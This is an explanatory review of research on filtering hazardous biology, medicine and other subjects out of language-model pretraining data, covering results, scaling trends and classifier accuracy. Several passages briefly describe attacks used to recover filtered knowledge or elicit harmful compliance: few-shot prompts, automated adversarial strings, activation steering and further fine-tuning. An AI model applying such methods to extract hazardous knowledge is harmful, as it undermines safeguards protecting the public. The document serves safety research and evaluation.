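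The strong filter used only the list of key terms in both phases, and removed 8.42% of the documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the final one. The weak filter was identical in the first phase. In the final phase, a classifier reviewed the documents the list had flagged and cleared about half of them, so the filter removed 4.96%. Even the weak filter was strict, because the classifier discarded any document it gave more than about a 1% probability of being hazardous.

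Filtering leaves less text, so a filtered model might do worse simply because it trained for less time. To prevent this, O'Brien and colleagues let the filtered runs go slightly past one full pass over their text, until they had used the same 550 billion tokens as the unfiltered run. This much repetition should hardly matter, since even two full passes lowered the CORE score by less than a point in Fang and colleagues' experiments. A filtered model might also do worse on hazardous biology because it had read less science of any kind. To keep the share of science similar, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with ones that the list had flagged but the classifier had cleared.

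As in the comparisons of quality filters, O'Brien and colleagues used a fixed recipe. Each run took about 15,600 hours of H100 time, or five days on 128 chips, which is more than twice the H100 time of a run at DCLM's largest scale. A compute contract of $476,000 covered all the pretraining runs. Building and running the most compute-intensive version of the filter added only 0.83% to the computing needed for one training run.

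### What the filters removed and what they left

Scores on the full WMDP biology test fell from 52.8% to 39.9% with the strong filter and 41.2% with the weak one. Because models can answer some of those questions from the options alone, O'Brien and colleagues relied mainly on two subsets: 868 questions with lettered options that are harder to answer that way, and 1,076 that work in cloze format. They also tried two more combinations of filters. "List" in the table means the list of key terms alone, and the general average covers MMLU, PIQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag:

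| First phase | Final phase | Hazard, lettered | Hazard, cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| List | List (strong filter) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| List | List and classifier (weak filter) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| List and classifier | List | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

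Centred accuracy shows the size of the drop more clearly. In the lettered format, the weak filter lowered it from 0.24 to 0.12, so half of the score above chance survived. In cloze format, it fell from 0.15 to 0.02 with the weak filter and to just below zero with the strong one. The cloze scores of all four filtered models are close enough to 25% that the models could be guessing. A reader could therefore conclude that the knowledge was gone or that half of it remained, depending on whether they saw only the cloze scores or only the lettered ones.

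The hazard scores are too close together to rank the four filters. With 868 questions, each score has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points either way, and the filtered models are all within 3 points of each other. The paper also reports only one model for each combination, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary between training runs. The filtered models score 6 to 9 points below the unfiltered model in the lettered format and about 10 points below it in cloze, and these drops are much harder to attribute to chance.

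On general tests, the filters did little harm. The clearest sign of harm is on MMLU, where both models whose final phase used the list alone scored 43.2%, against 44.9% without a filter. With the weak filter, the score was only 0.1 points lower than without one. The model with the weak filter had a general average 1.8 points above the unfiltered model's, but this is no reason to think that hazard filtering improves a model. Most of the gain comes from LAMBADA, on which the unfiltered model scored 47.1% in one of the paper's evaluations and 51.9% in another. With the scores from that second evaluation, the lead shrinks to 0.5 points.

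O'Brien and colleagues also tried to raise the hazard scores by changing the prompt. One attack put 16 questions with their answers before each test question. Another used an automated search to find a string of characters that would raise accuracy on any question it preceded. The filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one, and they were most resistant in cloze format. A third attack altered the models' internal activity directly. With lettered options, it was surprisingly effective at raising scores that had looked low under ordinary prompts, but it failed in cloze format. The researchers suspect that it brought out general tricks for multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge of biology.

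The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes hazardous material. Circuit breaking gave lower hazard scores when questions had lettered options, and filtering gave slightly lower scores in cloze format. These tests alone give a developer little reason to prefer filtering. The argument for filtering depends mostly on what happens when someone trains the model further.

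### Harmless biology as a separate test

A filter aimed at dangerous biology is most likely to damage a model's knowledge of the rest of biology, and an average over many subjects can hide that damage. High-school and college biology are two of MMLU's 57 subjects. If a model lost 20 points on both, its overall average would fall by only 0.7 points.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore divided MMLU. They grouped high-school and college biology as harmless knowledge that the model should keep, and put 53 subjects outside biology in a second group. They left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap too much with WMDP. A lower virology score could mean either that the filter was working or that it was removing too much.

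The unlearning experiments in the WMDP paper show that removing hazardous knowledge can also remove useful knowledge in related subjects. Li and colleagues' method, the best of those they tested, lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's hazard score in biology from 65.5% to 29.3% and its MMLU average by only 1.5 points. Scores in college biology were largely unharmed, but those in introductory virology fell steeply. A medical student would notice that loss, even though it has little effect on the average.

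Deep Ignorance gives less precise evidence on harmless biology than on the other abilities it tests. It plots the biology scores without printing the values, and its statement that filtering caused no apparent loss concerns abilities outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing nearly a tenth of the documents did so little damage, and concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. That may be right for a model's general abilities, but tests of physical common sense and text completion are weak support for it when a developer's users include biologists. A larger set of questions on ordinary biology and medicine would be more useful to that developer.

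The unfiltered model's baseline score also limits the result. It scores 52.8% on the WMDP biology questions, which is low for its size. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had far more training, scores 72.4%. A filter that leaves a little hazardous text in the corpus might look better on a lightly trained model than on one that has had more chance to learn from that text.

### Facts and tendencies

Filtering has worked much less consistently against toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. In 2025, two other teams, Maini and colleagues and Kenneth Li and colleagues, removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from pretraining corpora and then gave the models safety training. O'Brien and colleagues recount that the filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with hostile prompts than unfiltered models with the same safety training. Both teams suggested that a model may need some understanding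 of harmful behaviour to avoid it.

O'Brien and colleagues propose that this explanation applies to tendencies but not to precise knowledge. A specific laboratory fact appears in few documents, and a model that has read none of them can't easily work it out. Putting examples of virology questions in the prompt won't give it the answer to the next one. Rudeness requires no special information, so a model that writes fluent English can pick up an insulting tone from a few examples in the prompt, even if a filter removed every insult from its corpus.

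To test the idea, they took two chat models with 1.7 billion parameters from Maini and colleagues, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They attacked each model with prompts and with further training, and had GPT-4o grade the responses to 250 harmful requests. The filtered models were only slightly harder to corrupt by further training, and on average they were much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. This fits the proposal, but other differences from the biology experiment could also explain the result. The chat models were a quarter of the size and had been through safety training, and the test measured compliance rather than correct answers. A cleaner experiment would remove a body of facts and a tendency from the same corpus, and use the same training recipe for both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which reviews existing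 research, likewise finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

Researchers can measure a lack of knowledge at the end of pretraining, as O'Brien and colleagues did, but a tendency depends heavily on the safety training that comes afterwards. A filter that makes a model less toxic at the end of pretraining could still make the finished product easier to manipulate. A small-model comparison for a filter aimed at a tendency would therefore have to include the later training.

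### What developers say about their own filters

Most frontier laboratories do some basic form of safety filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), but published measurements of its effect are much rarer. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what developers had disclosed by 2025, including OpenAI's account of its open-weight gpt-oss models. They found that several developers mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none explained precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had judged the result.

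Anthropic has since described a hazard filter that it evaluated by pretraining pairs of models. Two documents from later in 2026 are less informative about hazardous knowledge. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists the composition of the pretraining text as one source of improved alignment, which is a claim about how the model tends to behave. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content, unnecessary personal data and duplicates, but its description gives no scores for a model trained without them. The report leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work.

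O'Brien and colleagues attribute the lack of detail to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. Cost is probably another reason, because measuring a filter's effect on the largest model would take two full-size training runs. A developer that uses smaller models instead has to assume that the filter's effects carry over to the larger one.

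## How model size changes the measured effect of a hazard filter

A filter can't take away knowledge that the model wouldn't have had anyway. On a multiple-choice test, apart from random variation,

largest possible drop = unfiltered model's score − chance level

Suppose a 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text scores 27% on a four-option hazard test. Guessing would give 25%, so even a perfect filter can lower the score by only 2 points, which is too small a difference to distinguish from luck on a test of 1,000 questions. A larger target model might score 70% without the filter, and the developer can't tell from the small run whether the filter would lower that score by 40 points or 5.

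Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found this floor in protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as other language models learn from text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, all for the same number of tokens. In one test, they compared the models' predictions of the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. On viral proteins, filtering lowered the average correlation by 0.124 at 3 billion parameters and 0.068 at 650 million, but had no significant effect at the three smaller sizes. A team that tested only models of up to 150 million parameters would have concluded that the filter did not affect this ability. Loss on viral proteins rose significantly at every size, so it was the more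 sensitive measure.

O'Brien and colleagues avoided the floor effect by using models with 6.9 billion parameters. All their pretrained models were that size, so the results can't show whether the filter's measured effect changes with model size.

### Medicine as a stand-in

Neil Rathi and Alec Radford couldn't afford to train models large enough to have measurable dangerous abilities. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, they filtered out medical text instead, because small models learn a measurable amount of medicine. Biology, the subject closest to medicine, was part of what they wanted the models to retain. They counted text as medical if it would be useful in a clinic, which included symptoms, treatments, immunology and virology but not psychiatry or public health.

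The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. Each trained on a compute-optimal amount of text from FineWeb-Edu, so the larger models also trained on more text. In early trials, even 1.8B models trained on ordinary FineWeb did badly on medical tests, which influenced the choice of FineWeb-Edu.

At each size, Rathi and Radford compared a model trained on unfiltered text with models trained under document filtering and two kinds of token filtering. Document filtering discards every document a classifier marks as medical, which was 18% of them. Token filtering targets only the medical tokens, which are words or parts of words, and leaves the rest of the document in place. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

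The researchers measured loss at every model size on medical papers from PubMed, biology papers from bioRxiv, and other papers from arXiv and PhilPapers. They gave multiple-choice tests only to the 1.8B models, because smaller models trained on unfiltered text were too weak to show whether filtering had worked. Even the 1.8B models needed fine-tuning on 122,000 practice questions first, which raised their accuracy on similar questions from 23% to 66%.

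After that fine-tuning, the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Their scores outside biology and medicine did not noticeably drop, though token filtering slightly lowered the biology scores. Token filtering also made correct answers to free-response health questions at least ten times rarer, while document filtering had a milder effect. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

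### Effective compute slowdown

Differences in loss are hard to interpret, so Rathi and Radford converted them into compute:

slowdown = *C*_f / *C*_b

*C*_f is the compute used to train the filtered model, and *C*_b is the compute at which unfiltered models reach the same loss on medical text. The paper's appendix inverts the ratio, but its reported figures follow this definition. They estimated *C*_b by interpolating between unfiltered models on a graph of log loss against log compute.

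Suppose unfiltered models reach a medical loss of 3.0 with 10¹⁸ operations and 2.5 with 10²⁰. A filtered model that reaches a loss of 3.0 with 10²⁰ operations has a slowdown of 100. If its loss is 2.75 instead, interpolation gives *C*_b ≈ 9 × 10¹⁸ and a slowdown of about 11, so halving the gap in loss cuts the slowdown to about a ninth.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown on medical text was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. The compute needed for compute-optimal training grows with the square of model size, so the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the model trained with tokens removed did about as well as an unfiltered one with 22 million.

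The second comparison is less reliable. The smallest model in the series, with 61 million parameters, used about 1/900 of the largest model's compute, so a slowdown of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the curve below the range of the main experiments. The loss measure also favours token filtering, because a model that has never had to predict a medical word will give it a low probability, whatever else it has learned about the subject. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this problem for loss masking, which is one reason they added the question tests. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on two of the three medical exams, so token filtering's advantage is real, but a ratio of more than 200 between the two slowdowns probably exaggerates it. The figure of 30 is more relevant to filters that discard whole documents, like O'Brien and colleagues'.

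### Why the slowdown grows with size

Both kinds of filtering had a larger slowdown at larger sizes. Medical loss still fell as filtered models got more compute, but more slowly than it did for unfiltered models. If the unfiltered loss follows *A* × *C*^−α and the filtered loss follows *B* × *C*^−β, with β smaller than α, then

slowdown = (*B*/*A*)^(1/α) × *C*^(1 − β/α)

If β is three-quarters of α, for example, 10,000 times as much compute makes the slowdown ten times as large.

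Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) speculate in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that the slopes differ because a small model improves on every subject mainly by learning grammar and common patterns of text, which it can learn from any documents. A larger model has already learned these, so more of its further improvement on a subject such as virology would have to come from virology papers.

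Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured something close to it. In one experiment, their models learned chess from records of games, and the skill they withheld was getting out of check. They left every move in the text but stopped training the models to predict some or all of the replies to check. Their formula compares the odds that a model gives to a legal reply with the odds from a fully trained model that is equally good at the rest of the game:

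odds with the skill withheld / odds without = (*f* + τ) / (1 + τ)

Here *f* is the share of the skill's examples that the model still trains on, and τ is how much the model learns about the skill from the rest of the corpus, relative to what the skill's own examples add. As the models improved at the rest of the game, τ fell from about 0.155 to about 0.0145. With no examples left (*f* = 0), the odds of a legal reply therefore fell from about a seventh of those of a model trained on all the examples to about a seventieth. Among models equally good at the rest of the game, τ showed no trend with size. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models is wider at larger sizes because larger models get better at the rest of the game.

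This formula fitted chess and a test on country capitals without adjustment, but other skills needed fitted parameters. Deleting every game that contained a check, which is closer to what a document filter does, had a similar effect to withholding the replies, though somewhat smaller.

The slowdown can also grow without any widening of the gap in loss. In the worked example, a gap of 0.25 gives a slowdown of 11 at 10²⁰ operations. If the unfiltered curve continues with the same slope to 10²² operations, the same gap gives a slowdown of about 17, because further reductions in loss take more and more compute. Glarou and Jaggi found just such a steady gap for document filtering. They too removed medicine from FineWeb-Edu, but scored their models by the loss on correct answers to medical questions, since accuracy can stay near chance at these sizes. The table gives the increase in that loss compared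 with an unfiltered model:

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 3.04 |

The effect of token filtering grew with model size, although part of the last increase may come from a stricter setting, which hid 20% of the tokens instead of 15%. The effect of document filtering did not trend upward. Rathi and Radford's slopes did differ, so the units don't fully explain their result, but the claim that filtering gets more effective with scale is safer when the effect is measured in compute than when it is measured by answers to questions.

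### Filtered models still improve

For a hazard filter, what the filtered model can do matters more than the gap. The power laws above also give the compute of the equivalent unfiltered model, which grows as *C*^(β/α). If β is three-quarters of α, a filtered model with 10,000 times the compute has a slowdown ten times as large, but its unfiltered equivalent also has 1,000 times as much compute as before. The filter's measured effect therefore increases even though the larger filtered model has learned much more medicine.

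Maiwald and colleagues' protein models followed this pattern. From 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation for mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without a filter and by 0.071 with one. The larger filtered model still predicted viral mutations better than the smaller one, but its gain was only about a third of the unfiltered gain.

Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, finds the positive results on filtering hard to reconcile with negative ones from OpenAI, and has called for scaling laws for filtering (*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*). One objection to the whole approach, raised in the same discussion, is that a model with a good grasp of chemistry and biology should be able to work out what was filtered out, and a model that can't isn't very smart.

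The chess experiments partly support this objection. Marosi and Antal trained some models only on games in which no check ever occurs. They then tested these models on pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, where the legal move in one position was illegal in the other. The smallest model, with 9.7 million parameters, preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% of pairs, and one with 163 million did so in 78%. Fully trained models did so in 93–97%. Chess has a few strict rules that every game illustrates, so the missing skill is unusually easy to infer. A laboratory detail that people learn only by trying it should be much harder to infer, but a general method of troubleshooting might not be.

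### Whether medicine predicts a rarer subject

Medicine made up 18% of the documents in Rathi and Radford's corpus, while a developer may want to remove a subject that makes up a fraction of 1%. Rarity moves the floor. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for scholarly references on 24 topics and scored how accurate the references were, from 0 to 1. They fitted

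quality = σ(*a* log₁₀ *P* + *b* log₁₀ *S* + *c*)

where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The formula explained 60% of the variation across 16 models. In the middle of the curve, ten times as many parameters raised the score by about 0.22 in most model families, and ten times as much literature raised it by about 0.08. By those figures, a topic with a tenth of the literature needs a model about 2.3 times as large for the same score. Near the floor, the rule fails: one 8-billion-parameter model averaged only 0.054. References are hard to recall exactly, so this floor is higher than it would be for most knowledge, but a size at which medicine is measurable may still be too small for a rare hazard.

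Two studies from 2026 tested rarer subjects at larger sizes. Roland and colleagues trained compute-optimal models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Cybersecurity, nuclear physics, virology and the programming language Lisp each made up 0.25% of the text. In the scaling runs, they kept virology and removed the other three. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects widened with size, while the two did about equally well on what the filtered models were meant to keep. This is the best evidence that the trend doesn't depend on removing a common subject. But the researchers measured only loss, trained one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above, and knew the subject of each document from its source, so they didn't need a classifier to identify it.

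Marosi and Antal removed 97% of the text on the programming language Rust from the training text of a 7-billion-parameter model. Rust made up 0.22% of the original text. The filtered model scored 52% on Rust terms, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model at the same general loss. Only 18% of the Rust functions it wrote compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. Marosi and Antal also used models of up to 1 billion parameters to predict how far withholding examples would delay six skills in 7-billion-parameter models, with an average error of 0.058 in loss. That is encouraging for small-model tests of hazard filters, but each prediction also used the training curve of a 7-billion-parameter model that had seen all of the skill's examples. A developer would need such a curve for the hazardous subject, or a good forecast of it.

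Results for a broad subject can also hide differences within it. In the protein experiments, retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the increase in loss among the viral families with enough test sequences. They were also the family the unfiltered models predicted best. In the family that includes influenza, the filter lowered the mutation correlation by only 0.018. An average drop for "virology" could similarly come mostly from well-documented viruses, while performance on the viruses that most worry a developer changes little.

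On this evidence, results for medicine are a reasonable guide to the direction of the trend, but they predict its size poorly. The slowdown of 30 was measured on one subject, with one classifier and one corpus.

### Documents that slip through

Rathi and Radford warn that filtering, which has worked better as models grow, could work worse beyond some size, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few documents that the filter misses. They ask for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

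Marosi and Antal's formula suggests that small models will understate the harm of missed documents. If the filter misses 3% of the relevant examples (*f* = 0.03), those examples raise the odds of a legal reply by only 19% compared with a perfect filter early in the chess models' progress, when τ was 0.155. Later, when τ was 0.0145, they triple the odds, because the rest of the corpus contributes relatively less and the missed examples account for most of the model's skill. The gap to the unfiltered model still widens, so the formula doesn't predict a reversal, but a leak that looks harmless in a small run could matter a great deal in a large one.

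Letting more hazardous text into training matters even for small models. When Roland and colleagues left half of the training text unlabelled, which caused the filter to miss many hazardous documents, an 800-million-parameter model still matched the loss that the unfiltered model had reached after 85% of its training. In Rathi and Radford's models of up to 521 million parameters, token filtering was about ten times less effective when it began only after 40% of training.

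A reversal would require larger models to learn more from each document the filter misses, and there are signs that they do. Work reviewed in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that accuracy on rare facts rises steadily with the logarithm of model size. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that models need fewer presentations to memorise a sequence as training goes on, and that the largest one-layer models could memorise a new sequence after seeing it once. Neither result establishes that a handful of documents would be enough for a dangerous ability, because using a passage takes much more than being able to repeat it.

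All of these experiments are far smaller than the training runs for which the question matters most. Rathi and Radford's largest run took about 4 × 10²⁰ operations and O'Brien and colleagues' about 2 × 10²², while even Llama 3 8B, a small commercial model, took about 7 × 10²³. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists scaling data curation to larger models and datasets as an unsolved problem. It also points out that a developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and then have to retrain the model from scratch.

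## When a filter's accuracy and the trained model's score disagree

In several experiments, the most accurate classifier did not produce the best corpus. Developers therefore can't safely replace most of their training runs with accuracy checks, even though checking a classifier against a few hundred labelled documents takes minutes and training a model on every candidate corpus takes days on many chips.

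### Human judgements of training text

While building DCLM, Li and colleagues asked 16 graduate students and professors in AI to judge whether documents would be useful for training a language model. The 499 documents were chosen at random from those that had passed the rule-based filters and deduplication. The instructions encouraged annotators to look at the tests used to evaluate the model, and gave a recipe for five-spice noodles as an example of a good document and a page of dial-in details for a church prayer line as a bad one. Three people judged each document, and the majority decided its label.

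Pairs of annotators agreed 71% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 281 documents (56%). Coin tosses would give 50% and 25%, so the labels are noisy but far from random.

Li and colleagues then compared each filter's agreement with these labels to the CORE score of a 1B-scale model trained on the text it kept. AskLLM, which prompts a language model to judge whether a page is suitable for training, matched the human labels best, with a ROC-AUC of about 82%, but the model trained on its selection scored only about 28.5 on CORE. Several fastText filters led to scores above 31, although their ROC-AUC was about 73%. The best and worst fastText filters matched the human labels about equally well, so a developer couldn't have used the labels to choose between them.

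Noise in the labels doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. A filter's accuracy on the 281 documents with unanimous labels predicted test scores no better than its accuracy on all the documents. The filter's agreement with people had a weak positive relation to scores on StrategyQA, a negative one on SQuAD, and no visible relation to scores on most other tests.

The disagreement may be partly due to ROC-AUC, which measures how well a filter orders the whole pool, whereas these filters kept only about the top 15%. A filter can separate readable pages from junk very well but still be poor at choosing among readable pages. If annotators call half the pool good, a filter that keeps 15% has to reject most of the good documents, and yes-or-no labels don't indicate which ones to reject.

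A filter that accurately reproduces a language model's grades may not improve the model trained on the filtered text. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier on the grades used to build FineWeb-Edu. The classifier identified pages graded 3 or higher with 82% accuracy, but the model trained on the pages it selected did no better on French tests than one trained without the filter. Filtering with a classifier trained on DCLM's examples worked better. The paper notes that FineWeb-Edu's own classifier is much larger than the one it tested, and that a more complex classifier might have helped.

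### Anthropic's six classifiers

Relying on accuracy seems more reasonable for hazard filters, because it is easier to say whether a page is about nerve agents than whether it is good for training a model. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. The harmless documents were its answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and the hazardous ones were answers to WMDP questions from a version trained only to be helpful.

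The researchers built six classifiers. One was a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples. Two used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each prompted with a different set of rules for what counts as hazardous. A fourth compared the predictions of an ordinary model with those of a model specialised in weapons text, and flagged documents that the specialised model predicted much better. The fifth was a fastText classifier, and the sixth simply searched for names on a list of dangerous items.

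One of the prompted classifiers had the best F1 on the synthetic documents, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the entire corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues scanned it with the fine-tuned classifier. They tried that classifier alone, with the list of names as a parallel check, and with the prompted classifier as a second step.

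To compare the three filters, they pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered and one on filtered text. They built the filtered corpus from a larger initial pool, so that both models trained on the same number of examples. For multiple-choice tests, they then calculated

relative score = (accuracy with filter − chance level) / (accuracy without filter − chance level)

A score of 1 means that the filter changed nothing, and 0 means that accuracy fell to the chance level. For prose and code, where they measured perplexity, the formula was

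relative score = 2 − (perplexity with filter / perplexity without filter)

so a 5% rise in perplexity gives 0.95.

The list of names brought no consistent benefit. Adding the prompted classifier to the filter made the hazard score slightly higher than it was without any filtering. A developer relying on F1 would have expected this classifier to help, because it was the most accurate.

Chen and colleagues suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. They also suggest that harm is hard to define in a prompt and easier to learn from examples. The synthetic test may also have favoured the prompted classifier because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was judging documents it had written itself. The prompted classifier's lead on that test was small, at 0.02.

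The order of the steps probably matters too. In a typical two-step filter, the second classifier reviews only what the first has flagged, so it can only put documents back, and each hazardous document it clears by mistake adds a miss. Enough misses could cancel the filter's effect, but they couldn't raise the trained model's score above that of a model trained on unfiltered text, so the slight increase is probably noise.

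### What a 33% reduction means

Chen and colleagues chose the fine-tuned classifier alone. At their selected threshold, it lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. With a chance level of 25%, the relative score is

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filter therefore lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, a third of the original 8.7 points above chance. This is the "33%" that Chen and colleagues report. Because the denominator is only 8.7 points, small errors in the accuracies become large errors in the percentage.

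Both accuracies come with an error of ±0.4, which Chen and colleagues don't define. If these are independent standard errors, the standard error of the relative score is

0.67 × √((0.4 / 5.8)² + (0.4 / 8.7)²) ≈ 0.055

The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is roughly 22% to 44%. The drop of 2.9 points is about five standard errors from zero, so the filter almost certainly had an effect.

The true uncertainty is probably larger than ±0.4, which seems to leave out the variation from the choice of questions. For one model answering each of WMDP's 3,668 questions once, that variation alone would produce a standard error of about 0.8 points. The 33% also comes from one of several thresholds, and a threshold chosen for its good results will tend to have benefited from chance.

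Scores did not drop significantly on any of the harmless tests at that threshold, though the mathematics results were noisy. At stricter thresholds, scores fell most in ordinary chemistry and biology.

### Better token classifiers made better filters

The medical experiments in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggest the opposite. Rathi and Radford labeled individual tokens as medical using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They found 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one.

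They then trained six classifiers to reproduce these labels. On held-out FineWeb-Edu pages, F1 ranged from 0.81 for an off-the-shelf model to 0.89 for one they had pretrained for the purpose. They set each classifier's threshold so that it removed exactly 20% of tokens, then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the remaining text. Filtering with a more accurate classifier generally led to a model that was worse at predicting medical text for a given loss on other text.

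This was a fairer test of accuracy than Anthropic's, because the held-out pages came from the corpus that the classifiers would filter and every filter removed the same amount. But the agreement between accuracy and loss is partly a result of the setup. Rathi and Radford used the same labelling method to strip unrelated tokens from the medical text on which they measured loss, so a classifier that matches those labels more closely removes more of the kind of token that the loss measures. Medical exams would have been a more independent check, but the models were too small for them.

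Even in this project, F1 can't rank filters of different kinds. The document classifier had an F1 of 0.94, higher than any token classifier's, but document filtering suppressed the trained model's medical ability far less than token filtering did. The document classifier's F1 measures agreement with document labels, while a token classifier's measures agreement with token labels. A document can be correctly labelled as medical even if much of its text isn't, and only about half the tokens in the flagged documents were medical.

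### Flipped labels and strict thresholds

To find out how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford took their best classifier and flipped its labels at random. If *a* is the classifier's accuracy and *r* the share of labels flipped, then

error rate = 1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *a*)

With an accuracy of 0.89, the error rate is 11% before any flipping and about 19% after flipping a tenth of the labels. As the error rate rose, the compute slowdown fell steeply at first and then levelled off, so the first additional errors did the most damage. A small difference in accuracy may therefore matter a lot between two good classifiers and hardly at all between two bad ones.

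Fang, Madappally Jose and colleagues (2023) had already found a similar pattern with images in *Data Filtering Networks*. They trained CLIP models to filter captioned images and gradually replaced the models' high-quality training examples with unfiltered ones. The models' accuracy at recognising images declined steadily, but their usefulness as filters fell sharply as soon as a small share of the examples was unfiltered. Across a range of CLIP models, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, did not correlate with the quality of the training set the model selected.

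Random flips don't imitate a real classifier's mistakes well, because they let through a little of every medical topic. A real classifier is more likely to miss one kind of document, such as forum posts or scanned reports, and the trained model could then learn one topic well without learning the rest. Two classifiers with the same error rate could therefore leave very different risks.

Rathi and Radford also tried removing a larger share of tokens with the same classifier. In large enough models, stricter thresholds gave a better trade-off between losing medical knowledge and keeping everything else, although loss on non-medical text also rose. Their explanation is that a strict filter removes nearly all the medical text but leaves some of the rest, from which a large model can still learn. They conclude that even a bad classifier can filter effectively if the developer sets it to catch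 almost all the targeted text and has the extra compute. That is plausible, but they varied the threshold only on their best classifier, so the experiment doesn't test the claim about bad ones.

Some token classifiers were trained on labels that take less work to produce, where each token got the label of its whole sentence or document. These classifiers were only slightly less accurate and made slightly worse filters. Accuracy and filter quality again fell together, though this comparison covered only one family of classifiers and one set of target labels.

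### A crude list that worked

The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* uses only a list of key terms, and it would compare very poorly with other classifiers. O'Brien and colleagues kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in papers on hazardous biology, which left 6,178 terms.

They checked the list against two sets of labelled documents. The last column, calculated from the make-up of each set, gives the accuracy of a filter that removes nothing:

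| Labelled documents | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of removing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly papers and rewritten papers | 58% | 98% | 0.73 | 69% | 57% |
| The same, plus web documents | 44% | 98% | 0.61 | 55% | 64% |

On the second set, the list was less accurate than not filtering at all, but filtering with it lowered the hazard scores about as much as the more precise filters did.

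The 98% recall doesn't show how many relevant web documents the list misses, because the web documents in the second set were all ones it had already flagged. O'Brien and colleagues could measure misses only on papers and on versions of papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and news-style articles to make the sample more varied. The rewrites probably kept much of the technical vocabulary. A web page that describes the same procedure in plain words might contain none of the listed terms.

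Those web documents are more useful for estimating precision. Llama 3.3 70B judged about 75,000 of them and labelled about 11% as hazardous. A less strict version of the two-step filter, with the classifier's threshold at 0.5, supports that estimate because it removed 0.94% of pretraining documents, about a ninth of the 8.42% that the list removed. Roughly nine out of ten documents that the strong filter removed were probably harmless, and the general test scores barely fell.

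### Misses and false alarms

F1 penalises a developer who would rather remove too much than miss something. Suppose, using numbers close to O'Brien and colleagues', that 10,000 of a million documents are hazardous. A broad filter with 98% recall and 11% precision has an F1 of about 0.20, while a careful filter with 80% for both has an F1 of 0.80.

| | Broad filter | Careful filter |
|---|---|---|
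| Hazardous documents missed | 200 | 2,000 |
| Harmless documents removed | 79,300 | 2,000 |
| F1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The careful filter has four times the F1 and leaves ten times as much hazardous text in the corpus. If one missed document does as much harm as losing *w* harmless ones, then

cost = *w* × misses + false alarms

and the broad filter is better whenever *w* is above about 43. For a developer with trillions of tokens to spare, that is a low bar. It would be much higher if the false alarms were concentrated in a subject that users need, such as ordinary virology.

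The list worked despite its low precision because one kind of error does more harm than the other. This difference explains the failure of Anthropic's two-step filter less well, because the prompted classifier was supposed to be good at avoiding both kinds. The gap between synthetic and real documents explains that failure more convincingly.

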